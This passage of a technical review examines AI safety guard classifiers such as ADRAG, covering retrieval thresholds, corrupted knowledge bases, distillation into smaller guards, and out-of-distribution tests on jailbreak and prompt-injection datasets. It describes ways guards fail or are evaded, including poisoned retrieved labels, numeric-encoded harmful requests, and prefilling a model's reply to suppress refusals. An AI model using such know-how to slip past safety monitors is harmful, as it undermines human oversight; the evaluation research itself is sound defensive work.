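The second and third versions differ in similarity threshold as well as in perturbation. Guo and colleagues used a threshold of 0.85 for the retrieval-only guard and 0.6 for the perturbed one, so the perturbed guard received examples with nearly every query, while the retrieval-only guard usually received the query alone. Either change could have raised the average. Separating their effects would require two missing runs, the retrieval-only guard at 0.6 and the perturbed guard at 0.85.

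| | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 0.563 | Not reported |
| Retrieval and perturbation | Not reported | 0.600 |

Guo and colleagues argue that the retrieval-only guard needs a high threshold to filter out noise, while perturbed training lets the guard cope with a lower one. They may be right, in which case the retrieval-only guard should get worse at a threshold of 0.6. If it scored 0.600 there instead, the gain would come from using more examples, and perturbed training would have added nothing.

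The published scores are inconclusive. Coverage rose most on WildJailbreak, by 98 percentage points, but F1 stayed at 0.950, which left little room for improvement. On the four datasets with more room, F1 rose by between 0.040 and 0.067 from the second version to the third, but larger increases in coverage did not consistently bring larger gains. Prosocial had the largest coverage increase of the four, at 80 points, and the smallest F1 gain.

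The recovery on Dynahate has the same problem. Guo and colleagues measured the 71% mismatch only at a threshold of 0.85. A threshold of 0.6 also admits entries less similar to the query, and their labels may match the query's more often, as in the Macbeth example. The perturbed guard may have done better on Dynahate partly because the lower threshold gave it less misleading examples.

The retrieval-only guard is also a weak baseline, because it probably had almost no practice with retrieved examples. Guo and colleagues trained it only on WildJailbreak, where about one query in 185 had a neighbour above 0.85. If neighbours were about as rare among the training queries, the guard almost always saw a query by itself during training. It then had to interpret neighbours for more than half of the Dynahate queries. Its gain of 0.004 on WildJailbreak is more likely to come from differences between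 training runs than from retrieval. Few queries had neighbours, and the plain guard already got about 95% of the dataset right, so retrieval would have had hardly any mistakes to correct. The average gain from retrieval is hardly larger, at 0.006.

Another missing comparison is a guard trained on noisy queries without retrieval. *RAG-Safe* (Salinas-Medina and Liu, 2026) suggests why this matters. Its system combined altered training texts, more varied retrieval and a decision rule that favours recall. Recall on unsafe content rose from 0.44 to about 0.56, while overall accuracy stayed at about 0.66. An ordinary classifier without retrieval behaved similarly, so Salinas-Medina and Liu conclude that the gains don't depend on the architecture. If accuracy did not change, the system must have raised about one extra false alarm for each extra unsafe text it caught, and lowering the threshold can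 have the same effect. The test was small, but they kept each paraphrase in the same split as its original, so the gain can't come from testing on rewordings of training texts.

### Extra text alone can change a verdict

A guard that wasn't trained on inputs with added text may judge them less accurately, even when the additions are harmless. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful queries and tested five guards: three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models. On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts. When the guards judged answers instead of queries, 8.4% of the verdicts changed.

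A single passage caused many of these changes, and adding more had only a modest further effect. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though usually somewhat less often than relevant ones, so the problem doesn't depend on the passages containing anything misleading.

On 1,569 harmless queries that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The guards raised fewer false alarms on these queries but missed more harmful queries, much as if the operator had raised the threshold for flagging. She et al. suggest that the guards associate informational text with safe content. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five guards, but for four of the five it increased the share of changes that were for the worse.

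Unlike in ADRAG's experiments, the passages here had no safety labels, and the guards had no training in reading retrieved text. The results therefore don't show that labelled examples make a guard unreliable, only that a developer can't simply attach retrieved text to an existing guard's input. They also support Guo and colleagues' decision to include imperfect examples in training, though part of the benefit of that training may just come from exposing the guard to longer inputs.

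### Corrupted knowledge bases

An attacker who can add or change the labelled examples can influence the guard without changing its weights. Ordinary labelling mistakes can have the same effect. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which retrieval made models more robust to altered queries but more vulnerable to attacks on the retrieved examples.

The harm a bad entry does depends first on how often the search finds it, so the number of bad entries in a knowledge base is a poor measure of the risk. *Membrane* (2026) describes a safety memory for AI agents that kept working when the researchers corrupted it at a rate of 20%. The success rate of jailbreaks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, although refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The search returned corrupted entries at most 7.5% of the time, and a second check removed over a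 third of those. The guard also treated the remaining entries as background information that it could overrule. In contrast, *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that an agent's general memory kept only 35% of its value after an attacker corrupted 1.2% of it, because a corrupted entry ranked first for every test question.

The damage also depends on how closely the guard follows the retrieved labels. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in Class-RAG's original library and removed the explanations. The guard then flagged 99.49% of the safe prompts it would normally pass, but passed only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's earlier safety training. Mislabelled entries would therefore mainly cause this guard to block harmless users. ADRAG's encoder had no comparable safety training before Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it, so its errors might be more evenly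 divided between safe and unsafe prompts.

Chen and colleagues say this test measures how well the guard follows instructions, and they want it to follow safe examples more closely. Guo and colleagues train their guard to keep its verdict when the examples contradict the correct label. Both aims are reasonable, but a guard that is given only an entry's text and label can't distinguish an operator's correction from a mistake, so the operator has to check entries before the guard uses them.

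ADRAG accepts a query reported by users or staff only if at least $k$ people or grading models have labelled it and all of them agree. Suppose $k=3$ and each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, independently. All three are right in 72.9% of cases and all wrong in 0.1%, so only about one accepted entry in 730 has the wrong label. Wrong labels would be more common if users coordinated their reports or graders tended to make the same mistakes. The rule also rejects the 27% of queries on which the labellers disagree. Many of these are probably borderline queries, where a labelled example would help the guard most.

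## Does robustness survive distillation into a smaller guard?

Guo and colleagues trained ADRAG's 395-million-parameter guard to cope with misleading neighbours. They designed a smaller model for real-time use and produce it by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher". A student can agree with its teacher on ordinary queries and still be much easier to fool, so its robustness needs a separate test.

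### What a smaller guard saves

Guo and colleagues timed their models on one Nvidia H100 processor at 300 queries per second. The teacher answered 90% of queries within 4.38 milliseconds and the 149-million-parameter student within 2.83. WildGuard needed 46.70 milliseconds and Llama Guard 3 needed 43.82. With about 2 milliseconds for retrieval, the student stays below the 6 milliseconds that they report for the whole system, while the teacher would slightly exceed it. (These figures make the student nine or ten times as fast as the large guards, though the abstract claims only "up to" 5.6 times.)

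The savings are larger when the teacher is an LLM. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) distilled the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 into a 435-million-parameter encoder. This cut peak memory from 28.8 to 3.4 gigabytes and the cost of processing one test set from 8.3 to 2.2 cents. For operators without a graphics processor, large guards take seconds per request, according to da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. Their distilled DistilBERT encoder took about 24 milliseconds on a six-core desktop processor.

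### What the teacher's probabilities add

The usual distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities. For a guard with two labels, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability that the prompt is unsafe and $q$ is the student's. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, found that it helps to add a smaller term for the correct label. Suppose the school's homework guard has to flag "Write the first paragraph of my essay on Macbeth", and the teacher gives it a 0.7 probability of being unsafe. The last column below weights the KL term by 0.6 and cross-entropy with the correct label by 0.4.

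| Student's probability | KL from teacher | Cross-entropy with label | Mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.022 | 0.511 | 0.217 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
| 0.82 | 0.042 | 0.198 | 0.105 |
| 0.90 | 0.154 | 0.105 | 0.134 |

The KL term alone is lowest at a probability of 0.70, while cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability approaches 1. The mixed loss is lowest at 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82, so with two labels, mixing the losses is the same as training on a blended target. When the teacher is wrong, the blended target still favours the correct label, but only if the teacher gives the wrong label a probability below 0.83.

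Near the decision boundary, the teacher's probabilities contain information that the labels lack. Suppose a number $s$ measures how much of the essay a pupil wants written, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If the training data contain only these two extremes, labelled safe and unsafe, any boundary between them fits the labels perfectly. A teacher that gives probabilities of 0.27 and 0.95 has logit differences of about −1 and 3 at these points. A linear student that matches both must compute $z=4s-1$, which puts its boundary at 0.25, where the teacher's is. It then flags a request for the first third of the essay, which a student with a boundary at 0.5 would miss. Real guards are not linear, so matching the teacher on the training prompts doesn't determine the boundary everywhere else.

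The teacher's probabilities convey less when it is nearly certain. Targets of 0.99 and 0.9999 produce almost the same loss, although the logit differences behind them are 4.6 and 9.2. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the teacher's and student's logits by a temperature during distillation. At a temperature of 5, the two probabilities become 0.71 and 0.86.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" suggests that a student can benefit from its teacher's training on perturbed inputs without seeing any itself. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a large network trained on images shifted by up to two pixels made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained normally on unshifted images made 146 errors, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities on those images. The shifts may account for only part of this gain, because the teacher was also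 larger and had other protections against overfitting. The experiment also didn't test resistance to deliberately shifted images.

A guard's probabilities carry less information than a digit classifier's because a guard has only two labels. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, grouped ten kinds of image into two classes. Ordinary distillation raised a small student model's accuracy from 89.1% to 90.1%. When the teacher also had to invent subclasses within each class and the student learned to match them, the gain was 2.3 points. Distilling separate probabilities for each category of harm might bring a guard a similar benefit.

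### ADRAG's three phases

A developer can finish training the teacher before distilling it, or train both models together. Guo and colleagues combine the two approaches with a schedule that determines which model's weights change in each epoch (one pass through the training data):

1. Teacher alone. The teacher learns from ordinary and perturbed examples, while the student waits until the teacher's output is worth copying.
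2. Both together. The teacher continues this training, and the student learns to match its current predictions on each batch.
3. Student alone. The teacher's weights are frozen, and the student continues to learn from its now fixed predictions.

An automated search chooses when to move from one phase to the next. The student's main equations contain only the KL term, but an appendix describes a search over mixed losses. Across 400 trials, weights of 0.6 for KL and 0.4 for cross-entropy worked best. Increasing the KL weight further made little difference, while emphasising cross-entropy made results less stable.

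The table gives F1 averaged over ten benchmarks, weighted by size. A trial is one training run with a particular combination of settings.

| Model | Average F1 | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 395 million parameters | 0.831 | 100 |
| Student distilled from it, 149 million | 0.821 | 100 |
| Same small model trained directly, 149 million | 0.792 | 600 |

Distillation closed about three quarters of the gap between the small model and the large one. The directly trained small model also learned from perturbed examples and had six times as many trials to find good settings, so a poor search is unlikely to explain its lower score. Guo and colleagues do not compare their three-phase schedule with ordinary distillation from a finished teacher, so the gain may come from distillation in general rather than from the schedule.

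### The same answers with less robustness

The perturbed examples appear only in the teacher's loss. In both equations for the student, the teacher and student receive the query with its ordinary retrieved neighbours. A student could therefore match the teacher perfectly in training but depend far more on the neighbours than the teacher does.

Suppose the teacher and the student are both versions of the homework guard that adds a weighted neighbour's label to its own reading. A pupil asks for a finished essay:

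| | Own reading | Weight on neighbour | Total, helpful neighbour | Total, misleading neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | +3 | 0.5 | 3.5 (flagged) | 2.5 (flagged) |
| Student | +1 | 2.5 | 3.5 (flagged) | −1.5 (missed) |

The two models give identical probabilities when the neighbour is helpful, so the KL term is zero and training has nothing to correct. The same holds for harmless prompts if all the signs are reversed. The models' probabilities differ only when the neighbour is misleading.

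ADRAG's student was probably trained on some misleading neighbours anyway, because one of its two training collections was Dynahate, where near-copies often have opposite labels. Guo and colleagues also write that they merged original and perturbed neighbours with every training query beforehand, so their code may have trained the student on more than the equations indicate.

The paper does not report attacking the student separately. The closest evidence is from the experiment with training only on WildJailbreak, where the student scored 0.518 on Dynahate and the teacher 0.516. The student therefore coped about equally well with whatever misleading neighbours the search returned, but a plain guard that read no neighbours scored 0.528. The student kept most of the teacher's accuracy on the main benchmarks, averaging 0.821, but how much robustness it kept has not been measured. A developer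 could measure this by giving both models the same misleading neighbours and comparing their recall at the same false-positive rate, then searching for neighbours that fool the student in particular.

### When the student also sees perturbed inputs

Researchers working on images once hoped that distillation would itself provide robustness. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed training a second network on the probabilities of a first, but other researchers later broke this defence. According to Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), it had worked by hiding the gradients that attackers follow, so a better search could still find the network's mistakes.

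Goldblum and colleagues then asked whether a student inherits robustness from a teacher that has it. Their own method, robust distillation, perturbs the student's input but not the teacher's:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta(x+\delta),\,T(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the teacher, $S_\theta$ is the student, and $\delta$ is the perturbation that most increases the student's cross-entropy loss, approximated by a gradient search. The student is trained to assign the altered image the same probabilities that the teacher assigns the original. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. All results use the same small student network, and each cell gives accuracy on clean images followed by accuracy under attack.

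| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, plain distillation | Student, robust distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 94.8% / 0.0% | 93.5% / 0.0% | 84.2% / 44.6% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.5% / 44.5% | 76.9% / 38.2% | 79.5% / 50.2% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.4% / 45.8% | 92.5% / 5.5% | Not reported |
| WideResNet, with consistency term | 84.9% / 56.6% | 85.6% / 21.7% | 82.6% / 50.4% |

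With plain distillation, the student of the adversarially trained ResNet18 kept most of its teacher's robustness, but the student of the adversarially trained WideResNet lost nearly all of it. The WideResNet student was more accurate than its teacher on clean images, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have preferred it.

The student's training inputs mattered more than the teacher's robustness. Robust distillation from a non-robust teacher produced a student that was right 44.6% of the time under attack, more often than any student plainly distilled from a robust teacher. Adversarial training of the small network without a teacher reached 46.9%, so doing better than that still required a robust teacher. Robust distillation and adversarial training each took about 41 hours, compared with 5 for plain distillation.

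Adding correct labels to plain distillation also reduced robustness. With the adversarially trained ResNet18 as teacher, a 1% weight on the labels cut the student's accuracy under attack from 38.2% to 28.4%. A 30% weight cut it to 7.5% and a 50% weight to 2.7%, while clean accuracy rose to about 92%. ADRAG uses a 40% weight, between the last two. The tasks and perturbations are too different to predict a similar loss for ADRAG, but the mix that gave the best benchmark scores may not be the most robust.

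Later work on images confirms that choosing the most robust teacher isn't enough. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even the most robust teachers can produce poor students, and that the size gap between teacher and student doesn't fully explain why. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute the problem to training examples that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about these examples, the student memorises noise, which eventually outweighs what it has learned. A teacher that is unsure about them does less damage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, propose training on two altered copies of each image, one that is hard for the student and one that is no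 harder for the teacher than the original. They report consistent improvements, also on small photographs.

### Distilled text classifiers under attack

Robust distillation is harder to apply to text. *MATE-KD* (2021) explains that the teacher and student usually represent words with different embeddings, so a perturbation of one model's embeddings has no direct counterpart in the other's. *MATE-KD* therefore alters the words themselves. This helps when an edit changes the correct label, because the teacher can score the new text. If a program turns "Write my essay" into "Rate my essay", a good teacher will give the new request a low probability of being unsafe. But if the edit causes the teacher to misclassify the text, the student will learn the same mistake.

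Small students can be easier to attack than their teachers. *RoSearch* (2021) tested students distilled from BERT against TextFooler's word swaps and found them less robust than BERT, which was itself not robust. Swaps found by attacking another model reduced the students' accuracy significantly, but less than swaps found by attacking the students directly. Testing a student with attacks made for its teacher would therefore make it look safer than it is.

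Da Cruz Filho and colleagues provide one of the most direct comparisons for distilled guards. They used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts as safe or as one of seven categories of harm, then trained several small models on those labels, without its probabilities. The training prompts included WildGuard's data, which contain disguised requests. The F1 scores below are averages over the seven categories, and the recall column combines all the harmful test prompts.

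| Guard | F1, plain prompts | F1, adversarial phrasing | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters (teacher) | 0.556 | 0.588 | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 77.1% | 10.3% |

DistilBERT did worse than its teacher on plain prompts and at least as well on adversarial ones, though da Cruz Filho and colleagues claim only a match on the latter because the confidence intervals overlap. However, it flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts, and recall rises with the false-positive rate across the three guards, so DistilBERT may just be stricter. Comparing the guards at the same false-positive rate could rule this out, but the researchers kept every threshold at 0.5. The adversarial prompts also came from an existing collection, so nobody had searched for phrasings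 that fool DistilBERT.

*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) distils a guard's effect into the language model it protects, which removes the need for a separate guard. The paper reports good results on adversarial prompts unlike those in training, but notes that the system inherits weaknesses from both original models. It leaves adversarial training during distillation to future work. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that distillation can make a chat model less safe, although learning to refuse a request is a different task from classifying it.

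### HarmAug: new requests instead of altered ones

Plain distillation can also fail because the student sees too few kinds of harmful request. Lee and colleagues address this by generating new ones. They ask Gemma, a small language model, to write a harmful instruction, and they supply the first words of its reply to make it much less likely to refuse. Other models write a refusal and a harmful answer to each instruction. Llama Guard 3 then labels the instruction alone and with each response. The student trains on the labeled examples from 100,000 such instructions and on WildGuard's data, with the KL and cross-entropy terms weighted equally.

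For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained the same student with ordinary word edits (synonym swaps, insertions, deletions and reordering). The table gives averages over four test sets and three training runs, and uses the area under the precision-recall curve to measure ranking.

| Guard | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| Student, original data | 0.727 | 0.796 |
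| Student, word edits | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| Student, HarmAug | 0.736 | 0.836 |

HarmAug's gain comes mainly from covering more kinds of requests. The method generates new requests rather than altering old ones, and clustering found 332 groups of similar instructions in the enlarged data, compared with 65 before. Ranking improved greatly on two test sets from other sources, while the score on WildGuard's own test set fell slightly, as one would expect if the new instructions filled gaps in WildGuard's data.

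Word edits produced half of HarmAug's improvement in ranking, though they lowered F1. HarmAug's ranking advantage over word edits depends on which model writes the instructions. When Lee and colleagues replaced Gemma with five other models, the area under the curve ranged from 0.812 to 0.822, about the same as with word edits. F1 was still higher than with word edits for all five. HarmAug's more varied requests therefore helped more reliably than word edits at the usual threshold, but the evidence that they improve ranking more rests largely on Gemma.

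Lee and colleagues also tried different temperatures and found that the teacher's plain verdicts worked better than its probabilities, so they used the verdicts throughout. Any extra information in the probabilities about prompts near the boundary did not improve the results for this guard.

The distilled student shared at least one of its teacher's weaknesses. Both did well against several established jailbreak methods, but neither could detect harmful requests written as numeric character codes. After further training on examples of this attack, the student detected most of them, while Llama Guard 3 still had difficulty. The collection has only 25 encoded conversations, all harmful, so the student may have learned to flag the encoding itself.

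## How do these guards perform on datasets absent from training?

Most of the tests so far changed one thing at a time, such as a suffix, a paraphrase or a retrieved neighbour, but an unfamiliar dataset can change topic, style, attack type and labelling standards all at once. Guo and colleagues say that ADRAG handles such changes, based on weighted F1 scores on ten prompt datasets. According to the main text of their paper, they trained ADRAG on two of the ten, WildMix (WildGuard's data) and Dynahate, so the other eight are out-of-distribution.

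### ADRAG on ten benchmarks

The baseline in the first column is an encoder the same size as ADRAG's teacher, fine-tuned on the same two datasets without retrieval or perturbed examples. The last two rows are unweighted averages calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned encoder, 395M | ADRAG teacher, 395M | ADRAG student, 149M | WildGuard, 7B | Llama Guard 3, 8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
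| WildMix (in training) | 0.892 | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.849 |
| Dynahate (in training) | 0.861 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.630 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.916 | 0.964 | 0.641 | 0.908 |
| ToxicChat | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.871 |
| ToxiGen | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.743 | 0.815 |
| Prosocial | 0.671 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.763 | 0.608 | 0.793 |
| CounterfactualFair | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.871 | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.868 |
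| JailJudge | 0.601 | 0.650 | 0.636 | 0.531 | 0.436 | 0.211 |
| ATTaQ | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.928 | 0.980 |
| HarmfulLAT | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Average of the eight OOD sets | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.862 | 0.775 | 0.806 |
| Average without JailJudge | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.880 | 0.909 | 0.824 | 0.890 |

The 395-million-parameter ADRAG model matches the average score of WildGuard, which is about 18 times its size. ADRAG beats the fine-tuned encoder on seven of the eight out-of-distribution sets and ties it on HarmfulLAT, with an average gain of 0.020. The largest gains are on JailJudge and Prosocial, where the encoder was weakest. The student has well under half as many parameters as the fine-tuned encoder and beats it by less than 0.01 on average.

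According to the abstract, the student reaches 98.5% of WildGuard's performance and beats Llama Guard 3 by 9.5% on OOD detection. Both figures match ratios of the averages above. The abstract also reports a 3.3% lead over GPT-4, but the table implies 5.4%. The 3.3% figure is consistent with the average for a different set of GPT-4 results in the appendix.

GPT-4's score on JailJudge depends heavily on how it is prompted. Guo and colleagues got 0.595 by sending GPT-4 the query directly and counting a refusal as "unsafe", 0.211 with a classification instruction written by people, and 0.400 with one written by GPT-4. Their main table uses the human-written instruction for every dataset because it was the most consistent overall. Replacing only the JailJudge score with 0.595 would raise GPT-4's average to 0.854, slightly above the student's. Leaving JailJudge out also puts GPT-4 ahead of the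 student, and widens WildGuard's lead over the ADRAG teacher from almost nothing to 0.017.

A weighted F1 of 0.211 is also much worse than random guessing. GPT-4 must have disagreed with most of the dataset's labels, perhaps because its instruction defined "unsafe" differently than the annotators did. The student's advantage over GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that the student is better at recognizing unfamiliar harmful requests. Its advantage over Llama Guard 3 is more reliable, because it is still 0.056 when JailJudge is excluded.

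### Were the eight datasets really absent?

The main text names two training datasets, but an appendix says that Guo and colleagues used the training split of "each dataset" both to train ADRAG and to build its knowledge base, and excluded all test prompts. The eight OOD sets came from unfamiliar sources if "each dataset" means only those two, but not if it means all ten. Another possibility is that the model trained on the two datasets but retrieved examples from all ten.

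The knowledge base probably contained examples from the test datasets' own training splits, at least in the ablation where Guo and colleagues trained the model on WildJailbreak alone. In that experiment, more than half of the Dynahate queries had a neighbour at the stricter similarity threshold, but hardly any WildJailbreak queries did. If the knowledge base had held only WildJailbreak prompts, WildJailbreak queries should have had close neighbours more often than Dynahate queries. According to the appendix, Guo and colleagues also split HarmfulLAT into 80% for training and 20% for testing, which they would not have needed to do for a dataset used only as a test.

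The scores suggest that the model's weights did not learn from all ten datasets. A guard trained directly on Prosocial would probably beat the baseline by more than 0.04, but retrieved examples alone could explain a gain of that size. Class-RAG improved far more on its test set when Meta added labelled examples from the same source.

If the knowledge base in the main experiment contained labelled examples from the test sources, the comparison with the fine-tuned encoder is uneven, because only ADRAG could look them up. The result would still interest an operator who has labelled examples from a new service and wants to use them without retraining, but it would not show that training on perturbed inputs had moved the decision boundary to cover unfamiliar queries. This would not affect the latency measurements or the comparison between teacher and student.

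Guo and colleagues also used the test datasets to choose training settings for the fine-tuned encoder. They ran 600 trials and kept the one with the highest average F1 on the ten benchmarks. That trial used all of WildMix and 20% of Dynahate, so even the mixture of training data depended on results from the supposedly unfamiliar datasets. They say they tuned ADRAG on validation data, but they also track its trials by average F1 on the same ten benchmarks and do not say whether the validation prompts came from those benchmarks.

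Picking the best of many runs inflates a score. If the runs differed only by chance, the best of 600 would average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The baseline had 600 trials and ADRAG's teacher 100, so selection probably doesn't explain ADRAG's lead over the baseline. But it makes both look better compared with WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which Guo and colleagues ran with standard settings.

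Even if training included nothing from the eight datasets, the table could not isolate the effect of perturbed training, because the baseline also lacks retrieval. The ablation separates the two effects but changes the similarity threshold too.

Guo and colleagues also report only weighted F1, which can hide large changes in recall and false positives. About 90% of the prompts in the WildJailbreak test set are harmful, according to the dataset sizes Fomin lists. If Guo and colleagues used the same set, a guard that flagged every prompt would score 0.86, not far below the baseline's 0.905 and ADRAG's 0.932. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate would show whether ADRAG separates harmful from harmless prompts better or has a threshold that suits this mix of prompts.

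### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-dataset-out test avoids doubt about which data the classifier was trained on. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary questions and emails. He merged a small password dataset into a much larger one, leaving 17. For each dataset, he trained a separate classifier on the other 16 and tested it on the one left out.

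The classifiers are linear probes, which take a weighted sum of an LLM's internal activations. Fomin tested them on datasets left out of training and, for comparison, ran ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes prompts to both training and testing. With Llama-3.1-8B as the LLM, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. The share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one was therefore 0.4% under cross-validation and 8.8% on the left-out datasets.

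Six of the datasets have an official test split, so Fomin could compare accuracy on unseen prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when that whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
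| Enron (ordinary office emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Enron contains only harmless emails, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. (The two columns use different samples from each dataset, which may account for small differences.)

The size of the drop is hard to predict from the type of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when each was left out of training in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. Results also depend on the LLM. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections planted in software tools' output, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Across four LLMs with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the AUC gap between the two kinds of test ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage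 points.

Differences in calibration could explain some of this gap. Fomin calculated the AUC from the pooled scores of 17 classifiers, and the best threshold varied widely between them. If one classifier gives every prompt a higher score than another, pooling puts some pairs of prompts in the wrong order even when each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Resetting the threshold for each new source could then recover part of the loss, if the operator has enough examples to set it.

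Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. When both AdvBench and HarmBench were missing from training, accuracy on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out jailbreaks or injections lowered accuracy by only about one point compared with leaving out single datasets. The plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench may have little in common with the other attacks, which mostly try to override or evade instructions. This supports the earlier suspicion that training on one kind of harm doesn't necessarily help a guard detect another.

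Off-the-shelf text detectors also made many errors on this collection. ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but only 8% of injections hidden in emails, tables and similar material. Deepset's detector flagged nearly every attack but also 82.4% of the harmless prompts. Fomin did not control what the detectors were trained on, so these tests are not strictly leave-one-dataset-out.

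### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

A classifier can score well in cross-validation by learning to recognize which source a prompt came from. Suppose a school trains a guard to block essay requests, using harmless emails from a parents' mailing list and essay requests from a chat log. The guard could learn that prompts beginning with "Dear" are safe and still classify new prompts from both sources correctly. It would then allow a pupil's prompt that reads "Dear Sir or Madam, please write my essay on Macbeth".

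Such shortcuts are easy to learn when a dataset contains only one class. Six of Fomin's 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies one of them also predicts the label. A classifier he trained on the same activations as the main probe identified the source dataset 89.1% of the time. Single-class datasets can't explain the whole problem, because accuracy still dropped by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of labels.

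To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active for any prompt. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept. For each feature $j$, he compared its weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight after leaving out dataset $i$:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

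If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the datasets but falls to 0.06 without one of them, its retention $r_j$ is 3%. The classifier had relied on this feature almost entirely because of that one dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 50%.

By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts. Eight of them were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were much more common on malicious prompts, so checking only how often they appeared would have made them look like real signs of an attack. The share of features counted as shortcuts depends on the retention cutoff, ranging from 14% at a cutoff of 30% to 56% at a cutoff of 70%.

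Deleting the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. His results show that the classifier could identify a prompt's source and that some of its weights depended on particular sources, but they don't show how much either contributes to the performance drop on new datasets.

### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

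The abstract of Fomin's paper lists adversarial training among the methods that failed to close the gap. This might look like evidence against training on perturbed prompts, but the experiment used domain-adversarial training, which doesn't alter the prompts at all. In its standard form, it adds a second classifier that tries to guess the source dataset from the guard's internal representation:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\;\big[L_{\text{label}}(\theta,\phi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{dataset}}(\theta,\psi)\big]$$

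Here $\theta$ produces the representation, $\phi$ predicts whether the prompt is malicious, and $\psi$ predicts its dataset. Training updates $\psi$ to reduce the dataset classifier's loss, and $\theta$ to increase that loss while keeping the safety prediction accurate. Training succeeds if the representation no longer reveals which dataset a prompt came from.

Perturbed training has the same min-max form as domain-adversarial training when it searches for the worst perturbation, but its adversary changes the input. It aims to keep the guard's verdict the same when the wording changes, whether or not the guard can still tell which dataset the input came from. In the school example, perturbed training might add spelling mistakes to "Dear Sir or Madam", whereas domain-adversarial training would try to remove the difference between emails and chat messages from the representation.

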